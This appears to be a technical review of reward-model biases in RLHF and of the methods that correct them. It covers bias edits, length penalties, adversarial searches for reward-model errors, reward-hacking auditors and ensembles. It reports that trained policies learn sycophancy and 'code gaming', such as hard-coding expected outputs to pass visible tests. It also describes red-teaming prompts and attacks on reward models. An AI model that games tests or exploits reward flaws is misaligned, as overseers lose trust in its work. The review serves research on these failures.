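All five reward models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percent on average. The edit reduced this bias in every model. In multiple-choice questions, the position of the correct answer affected the results by 2 to 28 percent, and the edit reduced that effect in three of the five models. The edits had little effect on general accuracy, which averaged 70.1 percent on RewardBench 2 before any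 edit and at least 69.3 percent after each one.

Removing a direction completely can still destroy useful information. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between each reward model's preference for high-confidence statements and whether the answer was correct. In one model with 8 billion parameters, removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, probably because that model's preference for confidence partly reflected whether the answer was correct. Removing only half of the component along these directions left the second model's correlation at 0.35.

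Fein and colleagues tested the length edit with best-of-64, but did not train policies. On AlpacaEval prompts, the edit reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score among answers to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04, and raised the length-controlled win rate for four of the five reward models. Average accuracy on mathematics problems rose slightly, from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. The edits also tended to shrink the gap between the scores of good and bad answers, which in reinforcement learning would act like a larger β. The scale of the scores doesn't affect best-of-N, so the smaller gap can't explain the improvement.

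### Why agreement is harder to remove

The edit did not solve sycophancy. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model answered correctly by itself and added a user's suggested answer to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models favoured it 24 to 63 percent of the time. The researchers could not find a linear edit that reduced this without reducing agreement with correct suggestions or causing other problems.

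We would expect this from the formula for the agreement penalty, because the penalty depends on whether the user is right, while removing an "agreement" direction applies the same correction to every prompt. Removing a direction that represents agreement specifically with falsehoods might work better, if the reward model has one.

Fein and colleagues also found that reward models' scores correlate with how closely a text resembles the output of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 but were as large as 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. They expect this bias, too, to be hard to remove with a simple edit, because style is mixed up with content and the effect of style varies by prompt.

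Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) report better results on sycophancy in *BIASREDUCER*, using a more elaborate edit. Their method changes only the final layer's weights. It prepares a separate edit for each of several features, such as length, formatting, confidence, hedging and agreement, and limits the strength of each so that accuracy on held-out comparisons falls by no more than a set amount. For a new dataset, it picks the features that most affect the scores there, without needing to know which responses people prefer. Combining several edits raised average accuracy on three bias benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. The 18-point gain was on comparisons in which style and human preference conflict, and it raised accuracy there to only 51 percent.

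Unlike Fein and colleagues, they also trained policies, using GRPO with the original and edited versions of a 7-billion-parameter reward model. They used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge the results.

| Policy and reward | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Original reward | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
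| Edited reward | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Original reward | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Edited reward | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

The edited reward lowered verbosity and sycophancy compared with the original, with no apparent loss of quality. This doesn't quite contradict Fein and colleagues, because a policy that agreed less with everyone, including users who were right, could also get a lower sycophancy rating. The ratings were also low to begin with. But the results show that correcting a reward model can improve the policy trained on it, not only the reward model's benchmark score.

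### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Correcting one bias can make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues showed this with an ordinary length penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model and β = 0.02. The reward was the reward model's score minus λ points for every 100 tokens. They ran four random seeds for each λ value of 0, 4 and 8.

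| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but it also made the model more confident while it answered far fewer factual questions correctly on TriviaQA. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so someone who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty had worked. RLHF without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the damage.

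Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, and describe it as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. At least part of the effect has a simpler explanation. Hedging takes words, so a length penalty also penalises hedging. Suppose a policy hedges half the time when it is unsure, a hedged answer is 30 tokens longer than a blunt one, and the reward model scores them equally. A penalty of 1 point per 100 tokens lowers the hedged answer's reward by 0.3. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy then hedges only 5 percent of the time, even though the reward model has no preference for confidence. If the reward model does prefer confidence, as Fein and colleagues found in all five they tested, the two effects add up. Neither effect directly explains why the model got more answers wrong.

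The same reasoning suggests that a length penalty could affect sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts describing a conflict in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt. In the training experiment, however, the length penalty produced no statistically significant change in sycophancy. A correlation between two features is therefore a reason to check for substitution, but does not guarantee it.

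### Outcomes that look identical on a benchmark

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction's result by comparing the policies trained with and without it. They check whether true reward changed, and whether any unwanted feature changed besides the one the correction targeted.

| True reward | Other biases unchanged | Another bias changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
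| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A penalty can overcorrect because it is too large, in which case a smaller one would help. It can also overcorrect because the penalised feature carried real information about quality, and then even a small penalty may do harm. Lamparth and colleagues add that the outcome can depend on which responses an engineer used to estimate the bias. A correction fitted to human judgements may work when one fitted to a language model's judgements fails.

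A small example shows why the outcome can't be predicted from a benchmark. In it, the reward model's score is the sum of length, confidence and true quality, each measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. The correction removes length from the sum. If the features follow normal distributions and β is 1, the optimal policy raises the average of each feature by that feature's covariance with the score. If confidence and quality are also unrelated, the average of each rises by 1 plus its correlation with length before the correction, and by 1 afterwards.

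| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Rise in confidence, before and after correction | Rise in quality, before and after correction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.5, 1.0 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5, 1.0 | 0.5, 1.0 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, 1.0 | 1.5, 1.0 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.5, 1.0 | Overcorrection |

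The four rows differ only in the reference policy. Suppose an engineer tests the reward model on a fixed benchmark in which length, confidence and quality are unrelated. On this benchmark, the corrected score no longer depends on length and tracks quality better. The engineer sees these encouraging results in every row, because the reward model, the correction and the benchmark don't change.

The proof in *Reward Bias Substitution* uses this construction with slightly different correlations. Any statistic calculated from the original scores, the corrected scores, the features and even the true quality of the benchmark responses is identical in all four cases, so it can't distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection. Adding questions or features to the benchmark doesn't help as long as its responses remain unconnected to the policy. A second theorem shows that measuring true reward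 and the other biases on the trained policies' own responses is enough to distinguish these outcomes, which follows almost directly from how the paper defines them.

### What the impossibility proof assumes

The proof requires the benchmark responses to come from somewhere other than the reference policy. If they come from the reference policy and β is known, an engineer can use the covariance test's weighting to estimate what both optimal policies would do. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this exception and note that, as usual, the estimate is weak for responses the reference policy rarely produces.

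The proof also compares four reference policies, whereas an engineer usually has one. It shows that a benchmark score can't guarantee that a correction works for every policy, but not that the score is useless for a particular one. The evidence for that second claim is empirical. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy.

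The definition of substitution is also very broad, because it counts any change in another bias, including a decrease. In the case that the proof labels harmful substitution, the second bias becomes weaker. Reversing the sign of one correlation, as in the table above, makes that bias stronger instead, so the theorem still holds. But an engineer can't tell from the label alone whether a side effect is bad, or from the theorem how often harmful side effects occur.

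A defender of single-bias corrections can also question the training experiment, which used one small policy, one reward model and a severe penalty. At λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens raises the reward by 2.7 points, which corresponds to a 94 percent preference for the shorter response under the Bradley-Terry formula. Fein and colleagues had also listed this reward model among those that already undervalue wordy correct answers, so the penalty may have strengthened an existing bias against length instead of correcting a bias towards it. The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can damage other behaviour, but weaker evidence about a correction carefully fitted to a measured bias.

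### How published corrections perform

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested a published correction that first estimates the bias, by fitting a smooth curve to the relationship between length and score, and then subtracts the curve. On AlpacaEval, the average absolute correlation between length and score across all responses fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, all four of the newer reward models penalised length after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. The length-controlled win rate fell in two cases and rose in two others, and best-of-N accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points for one reward model.

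A correction can go wrong in this way because it mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers. Suppose a reward model gives a 50-word answer to an easy question 1.0 and a 100-word answer 0.9, while it gives a 450-word answer to a hard question 2.0 and a 500-word answer 1.9. Across all four answers, the score rises by about 0.12 for every 50 words. Subtracting this trend increases the shorter answer's advantage on each question from 0.1 to 0.22. The policy chooses only among answers to the same prompt, where the reward model was already biased against length.

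Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough to establish a clean success. In five of them, true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of the five the evidence came from the survey team's own re-tests. One of those two was the method of Fein and colleagues, whose paper shares two lead authors with the survey. It failed for one reward model and improved results for the other four. Another 12 works showed that true reward rose in the resulting policy but did not report changes across a stated set of other biases. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on true reward in a policy. None of the 30 measured the resulting policy's confidence.

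The 12 works with higher true reward are the best argument for these methods. An engineer may reasonably accept a small side effect if the answers are better overall. But a judge that favours confident answers may rate a harmful substitution as an improvement. The harm from the length penalty appeared on TriviaQA, where each question has a known answer and a confident tone doesn't raise the score.

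Correcting several biases together leaves fewer for the policy to exploit. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) trains a reward model to ignore several unwanted features at once. It reports better accuracy on unfamiliar tasks and less reliance on those features in the policies trained with it. The impossibility proof still applies if the only test is a fixed benchmark. Tests on the trained policy's own responses can rule out that it exploits a different bias instead, but only among the features the tests measure.

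## Searching for reward-model errors and retraining on them

A correction can only target a bias that an engineer already suspects. To find other errors before training, researchers red-team the reward model by searching for bad answers that it scores highly, and then retrain it on the ones they find. The term "red-teaming" more often refers to attacking a chatbot with prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, such as a request for weapon instructions disguised as fiction. When the target is a reward model, the prompt can be ordinary. The chatbot may never have given such bad answers, but reinforcement learning could teach it to.

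The hard part is recognising a bad answer without asking a person. Many answers a reward model scores highly are good, so a search that only maximises the score will return both good and bad ones.

### How Adv-RM attacks a reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a second reward model in place of human judgement. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and the second one scores very low. They first rescale both models' scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If r₁ is the target's score and r₂ is the second model's, the attacker's reward is

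- r₁ − λ·r₂ if r₁ is above the reference policy's average for that prompt
- r₁ minus a large constant otherwise

They tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ, so the attacker gains far more by lowering the second model's score by a point than by raising the target's score by a point. With λ at 10, a response that scores 0.5 on the target and −3 on the second model gets a reward of 30.5. A response that scores 4 and −1 gets only 14, although the target probably overrates it by more. A response that scores 4 on both models gets −36.

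The first test of Adv-RM used a gold reward model. Under the strict criterion, an attack succeeded if the target model scored the response above average while the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on 93 percent of training prompts and 100 percent of test prompts. Its success on training prompts fell to 16 percent when the two reward models had equal weight. It fell to zero without the threshold on r₁, because the attacker could then earn a high reward for text that both models scored badly.

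They then attacked three public reward models that had done well on RewardBench. Here an attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacker's response above an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one.

| Reward model attacked | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 | Success, Llama 405B | Example of overrated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | The prompt, repeated |
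| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | Gibberish inside a long answer |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | Text without punctuation |

Attacks on one model rarely worked on another, so an engineer can't rely on a list of failures from someone else's reward model. Llama 405B confirmed far fewer of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model than people did. Both are Llama models, so they may make some of the same errors.

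### Retraining on the failures

To build training data, Bukharin and colleagues keep the attacker's responses that score above the threshold on the target and for which r₁ − λ·r₂ is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the reference policy's average. They pair each one with a response from the reference policy that the target scores above average. They mark the reference policy's response as preferred and the attacker's as rejected, without human labelling. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch. Then they train a new attacker against the new reward model and repeat.

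Labelling the pairs automatically is reasonable when the disagreement is extreme. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.70 among the attacker's responses but only −0.05 among the reference policy's, so ordinary disagreement barely predicts quality.

The retrained reward models made later RLHF runs more stable. With real preference data, the policy stayed better than the initial model for two to three times as many steps as in conventional RLHF. The best gold score during a run improved only slightly, so, like Preference as Reward, the method mainly helps engineers who train for a long time or can't tell when to stop. Reward-model accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3 to 84.0 percent. The whole process, with two rounds, took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for conventional RLHF.

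The size of the improvement from this repair is a little surprising, because ordinary training rarely exploits the kind of failure that the attacker finds. When Bukharin and colleagues deliberately trained a policy for three times too long against the original reward model, fewer than 3 percent of its responses met the strict criterion for a successful attack. Many of the responses were still good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Adv-RM therefore seems better suited to tail errors than to the mild, consistent biases that ordinary training amplifies. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety in the attacker's responses.

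### Why the attacks stopped working

Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds, when the attack no longer succeeded. This shows that the reward model had become robust to that attacker, but many errors could remain. The attacker gets little reward for finding an error that both reward models make, so its training doesn't steer it towards such errors. It also starts as an ordinary chat model and learns only from responses it writes, so it will probably miss errors on responses that such a model almost never writes.

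Retraining can also remove the disagreement between the models without removing an error. Suppose the target correctly gives a cautious answer an above-average score, while the second model scores it very low because it wrongly penalises caution. Adv-RM would treat the answer as a successful attack and label it as rejected. The retrained target would then score the answer low too, so the attack would no longer work, but only because both models were now wrong.

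*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that errors remain. The paper compares policies trained with PPO after Adv-RM repaired the reward model with policies trained using its own method. This method trains an attacker, the Hacker, against a classifier, the Auditor, which learns to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activations. It then either retrains the reward model on the Hacker's responses or, in its main version, uses the Auditor to reduce the reward for suspicious responses. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. "Code gaming" means passing visible tests by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs.

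| Training | Sycophancy | Code gaming | Length in tokens | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 3.8% | 142 | 44.8 |
| PPO, original reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% | 341 | 79.2 |
| PPO after Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% | 198 | 72.8 |
| PPO after retraining on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 32.3% | 184 | 70.4 |
| PPO with the Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% | 157 | 78.6 |

Adv-RM prevented about 60 percent of the increase in sycophancy and 39 percent of the increase in code gaming. Beigi and colleagues attribute the rest to biases that both reward models had learned from the same data. This is plausible, because disagreement between reward models can't reveal an error they all share. But Beigi and colleagues developed a competing method, and may have tuned it more carefully than Adv-RM. Even retraining on their own attacker's responses left a good deal of exploitation, so the search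 for errors isn't the only limitation.

### Repairing the policy and the reward model together

If the policy gives harmful answers and the reward model scores them highly, further training will not remove those answers. *ARES*, by Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), searches for these joint failures and repairs both models.

Their search red-teams both the chatbot and the reward model. A language model with its safety training removed builds each prompt from a harmful topic, a believable persona, a goal and a persuasive tactic. In one prompt, a supposed forensics expert asks for steps to make a deepfake to show a jury. The same model then writes a harmful answer and a safe one, which the reward model scores. The chatbot also answers the prompt, and another language model rates how harmful its answer is. Combinations of topic, persona, goal and tactic that expose a failure become more likely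 in later prompts.

Liang and colleagues tested this on a policy with 1.7 billion parameters and a reward model with 4 billion. The search produced 4,000 examples in nine hours, and 63.5 percent of its attempts exposed a failure. They first retrained the reward model on the cases it had scored wrongly, mixed with general preference data and examples of harmless requests that a model should not refuse. Then they trained the policy against the repaired reward model, using the prompts that the policy had answered harmfully. The first column below shows the policy after ordinary RLHF for helpfulness, and the middle column shows it after the same two-stage repair with a general safety dataset of 10,800 comparisons.

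| Measure | Before repair | General safety data | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers on StrongReject | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| Safe answers on HarmBench | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Harmless requests refused | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 48% | 61% | 56% |

Repairing the reward model seems to have contributed to the improvement. When only the policy was trained, using 3,000 prompts and the original reward model, 86 percent of its answers on HarmBench were safe. Repairing both models with 2,000 examples brought this to 91 percent. The repaired reward model's average accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench also rose from 93.2 to 97.6 percent, while its accuracy on chat and reasoning barely changed.

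A second search of the repaired system exposed failures in 4.3 percent of attempts. That is a large drop, but the second search used the same method as the first, a limitation shared with Adv-RM's two rounds. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach covers only single-turn text and does not defend against some known attacks, such as strings of nonsense characters added to a prompt. They describe most of the remaining failures as ambiguous cases, where more training would mainly make the model refuse too much.

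ARES also doesn't optimise its harmful answers against the reward model. It finds harmful content that the reward model fails to penalise, but has no specific way to find long, flattering or meaningless answers that score highly. Its results are therefore stronger evidence about safety training than about reward hacking in general.

### Searching without a list of suspected features

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses the reward model to guide the search, so it needs neither a second reward model nor a list of possible biases. Its method, REFORM, first trains a policy on the preference data with every label reversed, so that the policy tends to write bad responses. At each token, REFORM takes this policy's most likely continuations and picks one that the reward model scores highly and that still reads naturally. The result should be a bad response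 with a high score. To find good responses with low scores, REFORM starts from a policy trained on the correct labels and searches for a low reward instead.

Pathmanathan and Huang apply this search to the 5 percent of training pairs that the reward model already ranks most confidently. A new bad response counts as a failure if it scores higher than the original preferred response, and a new good one counts if it scores lower than the original rejected response. Retraining on these failures made the reward model more robust to added verbosity, repetition and misspellings, though slightly less robust to capitalised harmful words. In a later version of the paper, they report an average improvement of 35 to 45 percent. They also found that a Qwen reward model, but not a Mistral one, was vulnerable to switches between languages, which a fixed list of features might easily have omitted.

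However, REFORM was clearly better than simpler searches only at finding good responses with low scores. At finding bad responses with high scores, which a policy learns to exploit, it did about as well as random changes to the text or as prompts based on known features. Even so, Gemini rated policies trained on the repaired reward as somewhat less harmful.

REFORM returns examples without explaining them. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) instead uses a language model to describe possible biases in words and refine those descriptions repeatedly. It found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading public reward model, often favours responses with redundant spaces or invented facts. It also found that refining candidates over several generations worked better than generating many at once and keeping the best. A description is easier to check than a set of examples,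 and an engineer can use it to count how often the feature appears in a policy's responses.

### What the new training pairs teach

Automatic labels can pass bias in the original preferences on to the retrained reward model. REFORM labels answers as good or bad using policies trained on those preferences. If labellers favoured agreement with false claims, the policy trained on reversed labels will tend to correct the user. The search will then produce corrections and label them as bad, and retraining will lower their scores. The method can fix cases where the reward model departs from its training data, but not errors in the data. Adv-RM takes its labels from a second reward model, and in ARES one language model writes both answers. New human labels would help with errors that people recognise, but less with preferences that the labellers share.

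Retraining on corrective pairs can also overcorrect an error. Suppose a reward model slightly overrates long answers, and an engineer adds pairs in which only the rejected answer is padded. The Bradley-Terry loss on these pairs keeps falling as the penalty for length grows, so training can continue past the point where length is neutral and leave the model underrating long answers. Fein and colleagues suspect this kind of overcorrection in several newer reward models. Including some pairs in which the longer answer is better would reduce the risk.

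The repair in *RewardExplainer* inserts features that a reward model favours into rejected responses, leaves the preferred responses unchanged, and trains on the new pairs. One of these features is a precise statement of uncertainty, such as a confidence range. Such a statement can make a poor answer look more careful than it is, but it can also be honest. Training on pairs in which only the rejected answers express uncertainty could therefore strengthen the bias against uncertainty that Fein and colleagues found.

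The retraining improved accuracy on a benchmark of reward-hacking responses, but much of the improvement came simply from training on more data. The third column below shows a control in which the researchers added the same number of ordinary comparisons instead. The last column gives accuracy on JudgeBench, a more general test, before and after training on the targeted pairs.

| Reward model | Before | Ordinary pairs | Targeted pairs | General accuracy |
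|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% | 58.6% → 60.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% | 63.5% → 62.2% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% | 70.7% → 70.3% |

Ordinary pairs accounted for 60 to 71 percent of the improvement here. The targeted pairs had a clearer advantage on a second bias benchmark, at least for the first two models.

Other evidence suggests that the effect of repair varies by model. REFORM lowered accuracy on ordinary test pairs from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on another. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the differences are about three and nine pairs, too few to show a real decline. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned five reward models on pairs with deliberately altered features, as a comparison for BIASREDUCER. Accuracy rose by 7.1 points on one bias benchmark and 15.0 on another for RM-Mistral-7B,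 but fell by 0.8 and 2.5 points for InternLM2-7B, even though the new data was meant to improve results on this kind of test. An engineer should therefore test each repaired model separately, preferably by training a policy against it.

### Attacking the shaped reward

These studies all attacked the reward model's own score, at most after rescaling it. None searched for failures in the reward that a policy receives after ordinary shaping, such as a cap or a length penalty, so their results are evidence about optimisation in general. Shaping can remove some of the failures found by searching the model's own score and create others that search can't find.

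Suppose an engineer subtracts 1 point for every 100 tokens. A typical 300-token answer with a raw score of 1.0 then earns −2.0, while a useless five-token reply with a raw score of 0.2 earns 0.15, so training would favour the useless reply. Adv-RM would never select that reply, because its raw score is below average. The reward model correctly ranks the full answer higher, so the fault lies in the penalty, and retraining the reward model is the wrong fix.

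A cap or sigmoid creates no new errors of this kind, but it changes which errors matter most. An attacker that maximises the raw score may keep finding garbage outputs whose reward a cap has already greatly reduced, and miss a moderate bias below the cap. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify score gaps too small to count as failures in any attack. When step scores are summed, testing steps one at a time would not detect padding.

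Beigi and colleagues come closest to attacking a shaped reward. If r is the reward model's score and A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that a response is genuine, their Hacker maximises r + λ·log A, apart from the KL penalty. They then train the final policy on a different formula, r·A^γ, where γ controls how strongly the Auditor reduces the reward. The two formulas have different weak points when scores are negative. Suppose λ and γ are both 1, and a poor but honest answer (r = −1, A = 0.9) is compared with a worse, suspicious one (r = −2, A = 0.1). The Hacker's formula gives them −1.1 and −4.3, correctly ranking the honest answer higher, but the final-training formula gives them −0.9 and −0.2, ranking the suspicious one higher. Shifting all the scores above zero would prevent this, but an attack on the first formula would not reveal that the shift is needed.

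An engineer could adapt Adv-RM to attack a shaped reward with a small change. They would replace r₁ with the shaped reward, compute the threshold from the reference policy's shaped rewards, and leave the second reward model's score unchanged. Comparing the raw and shaped rewards for each failure would then show whether to retrain the reward model or change the shaping. Dividing by a group's standard deviation would be harder to include, because a response's reward then depends on the other responses in its group.

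## Scoring with several reward models

Adv-RM uses a second reward model to find errors before training. Engineers can also use an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models throughout training. This works to the extent that each model's errors come from chance, because a response that exploits one model's chance errors will often fail to exploit the others. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the ten gave widely different scores to one answer about who created Superman. But if all the models overrate the same responses, combining their scores may not help.

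### What each rule assumes

The simplest rule takes the mean of the scores, which assumes that the reward models' errors differ and largely cancel out. Taking the minimum assumes that at least one model does not overrate the response, and taking the median assumes that most models are roughly right. Another rule subtracts a multiple of the scores' spread from their mean, which assumes that the models disagree about the responses that some of them overrate. This penalty corrects the reward, so it is a form of reward shaping.

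Suppose five reward models score four responses to the same prompt. The last column subtracts half the variance of the five scores.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good answer | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Garbage that one model overrates | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −6.0 |
| Unusual but better answer | 3, 2, 1.5, 1, −0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
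| Padded answer that all overrate by 0.5 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The mean divides the garbage response's error by five, but the response still ranks first. The minimum and the variance penalty both reject it, but they also rank the unusual answer below the ordinary one, because the models give the unusual answer different scores. None of these rules lowers the padded answer's score.

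Banerjee and Gopalan use the spread to adjust the KL constraint instead of the score. They make the constraint stricter for responses whose scores vary more across the models. In a simulation, this made bad results less likely by reducing the standard deviation of the policy's true reward from 0.13 to 0.04, but it didn't change the average. Their theory assumes that each response's error is independent and averages zero, which excludes systematic errors.

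### Early results with a gold reward model

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste and colleagues, was the first study of ensembles as a defence against overoptimisation in RLHF. They used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to label comparisons, and in some runs they flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They then trained five proxy reward models, each with 44 million parameters, on the same data. The five differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data.

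With best-of-12,500, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30 percent higher than the average for a single proxy when the labels were clean, and up to about 75 percent higher when they were noisy. With noisy labels, taking the mean of the reward models' scores still led to overoptimisation, but taking the minimum or penalising variance did not. All the rules used the same five reward models, so comparing them shows the effect of the shaping alone.

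Under PPO, taking the minimum score or penalising variance reduced overoptimisation, but stopping it also required a small KL penalty. A β of 0.01 was enough and did not noticeably lower the gold score. A single reward model needed a β of 0.2, which lowered the final score considerably. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5 times during training on the mean, but only about 20 percent with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had apparently moved towards responses that only some of the models overrated. Ensembles of four models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and adding a fifth model helped little.

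*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a design that needs less compute than separate reward models because three scoring layers share the rest of one network. Under PPO, it reduced overoptimisation compared with a single reward model. But the three scores depend on the same internal features, so their errors are probably more alike than those of three separate models.

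The label errors that Coste and colleagues added were random, which favoured ensembles. Like other experiments with a gold model, theirs couldn't test what happens when human labellers share a bias and all five reward models learn it.

### Errors that survive different pretraining

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed. They fine-tuned each five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing factually consistent news summaries.

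The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they differed much more on responses that one of them had selected. When the largest models were used for best-of-64 selection on Reddit summaries, the average score from the selecting model rose from 0.67 to 2.88. The selected summaries averaged 2.63 when scored by models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed, and 2.35 when scored by models with different pretraining. The apparent gain therefore shrank to 89 percent of its size under models with the same pretraining, and to 76 percent under the others.

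A likely explanation is that a reward model gets most of its internal features from pretraining, while fine-tuning mainly determines how much each feature counts. Two reward models built on the same pretrained model therefore tend to misjudge the same unfamiliar text, and averaging their scores keeps the error. Ensembles with different pretraining did better. On the Reddit summaries, the evaluator, a larger reward model, preferred the selected summary to an ordinary one 90.0 percent of the time when the ensemble's members had different pretraining, 87.3 percent when they differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3 percent for a single model. The way scores were combined mattered less, since using the minimum instead of the mean with different pretraining only lowered the figure to 88.3 percent.

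Neither kind of ensemble eliminated overoptimisation under PPO. The table shows the evaluator's average score for policies trained on Reddit summaries against the smallest reward models. Each ensemble's reward was the mean of its members' scores.

| Reward | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | −0.40 | −1.78 |
| Five models, different fine-tuning | −0.39 | −1.31 |
| Five models, different pretraining | −0.37 | −0.82 |

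Weakening the KL penalty reduced quality in every row, although pretraining the reward models differently prevented about two-thirds of the loss. The evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the smaller models, so it may have missed some of the damage. PaLM 2, a separately trained language model, detected more reward hacking when it judged the results.

Eisenstein and colleagues also identified behaviours that the ensembles failed to prevent. In the helpfulness data, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After training against an ensemble whose members had different pretraining, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the original post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary is less likely to contain a factual error. Policies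 trained against individual members changed in similar ways.

Averaging reward models doesn't remove an error they all share, because an ensemble's reward gap for a feature is the average of its members' gaps. If five models all overrate agreement by 0.5, their mean overrates it by 0.5 too, and training amplifies agreement as much as it would with one model.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove this more generally for the optimal policy. If the members' errors average out to zero, adding members brings the policy closer to the optimal policy for the true reward. If the members share an error, the policy instead approaches the optimal policy for the true reward plus that error.

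### Averaging the weights

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) combine several reward models into one by averaging each weight across the models. They fine-tune the models from the same pretrained model, varying the learning rate, the order of the data and sometimes the checkpoint from which fine-tuning starts. Scoring with the averaged model takes no more computation than scoring with a single reward model, whereas an ordinary ensemble of six takes six times as much.

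WARM can average the weights of its reward models because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model stay close enough for the average to remain accurate. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless model. WARM therefore can't combine models with different pretraining, although this was the more useful kind of diversity in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

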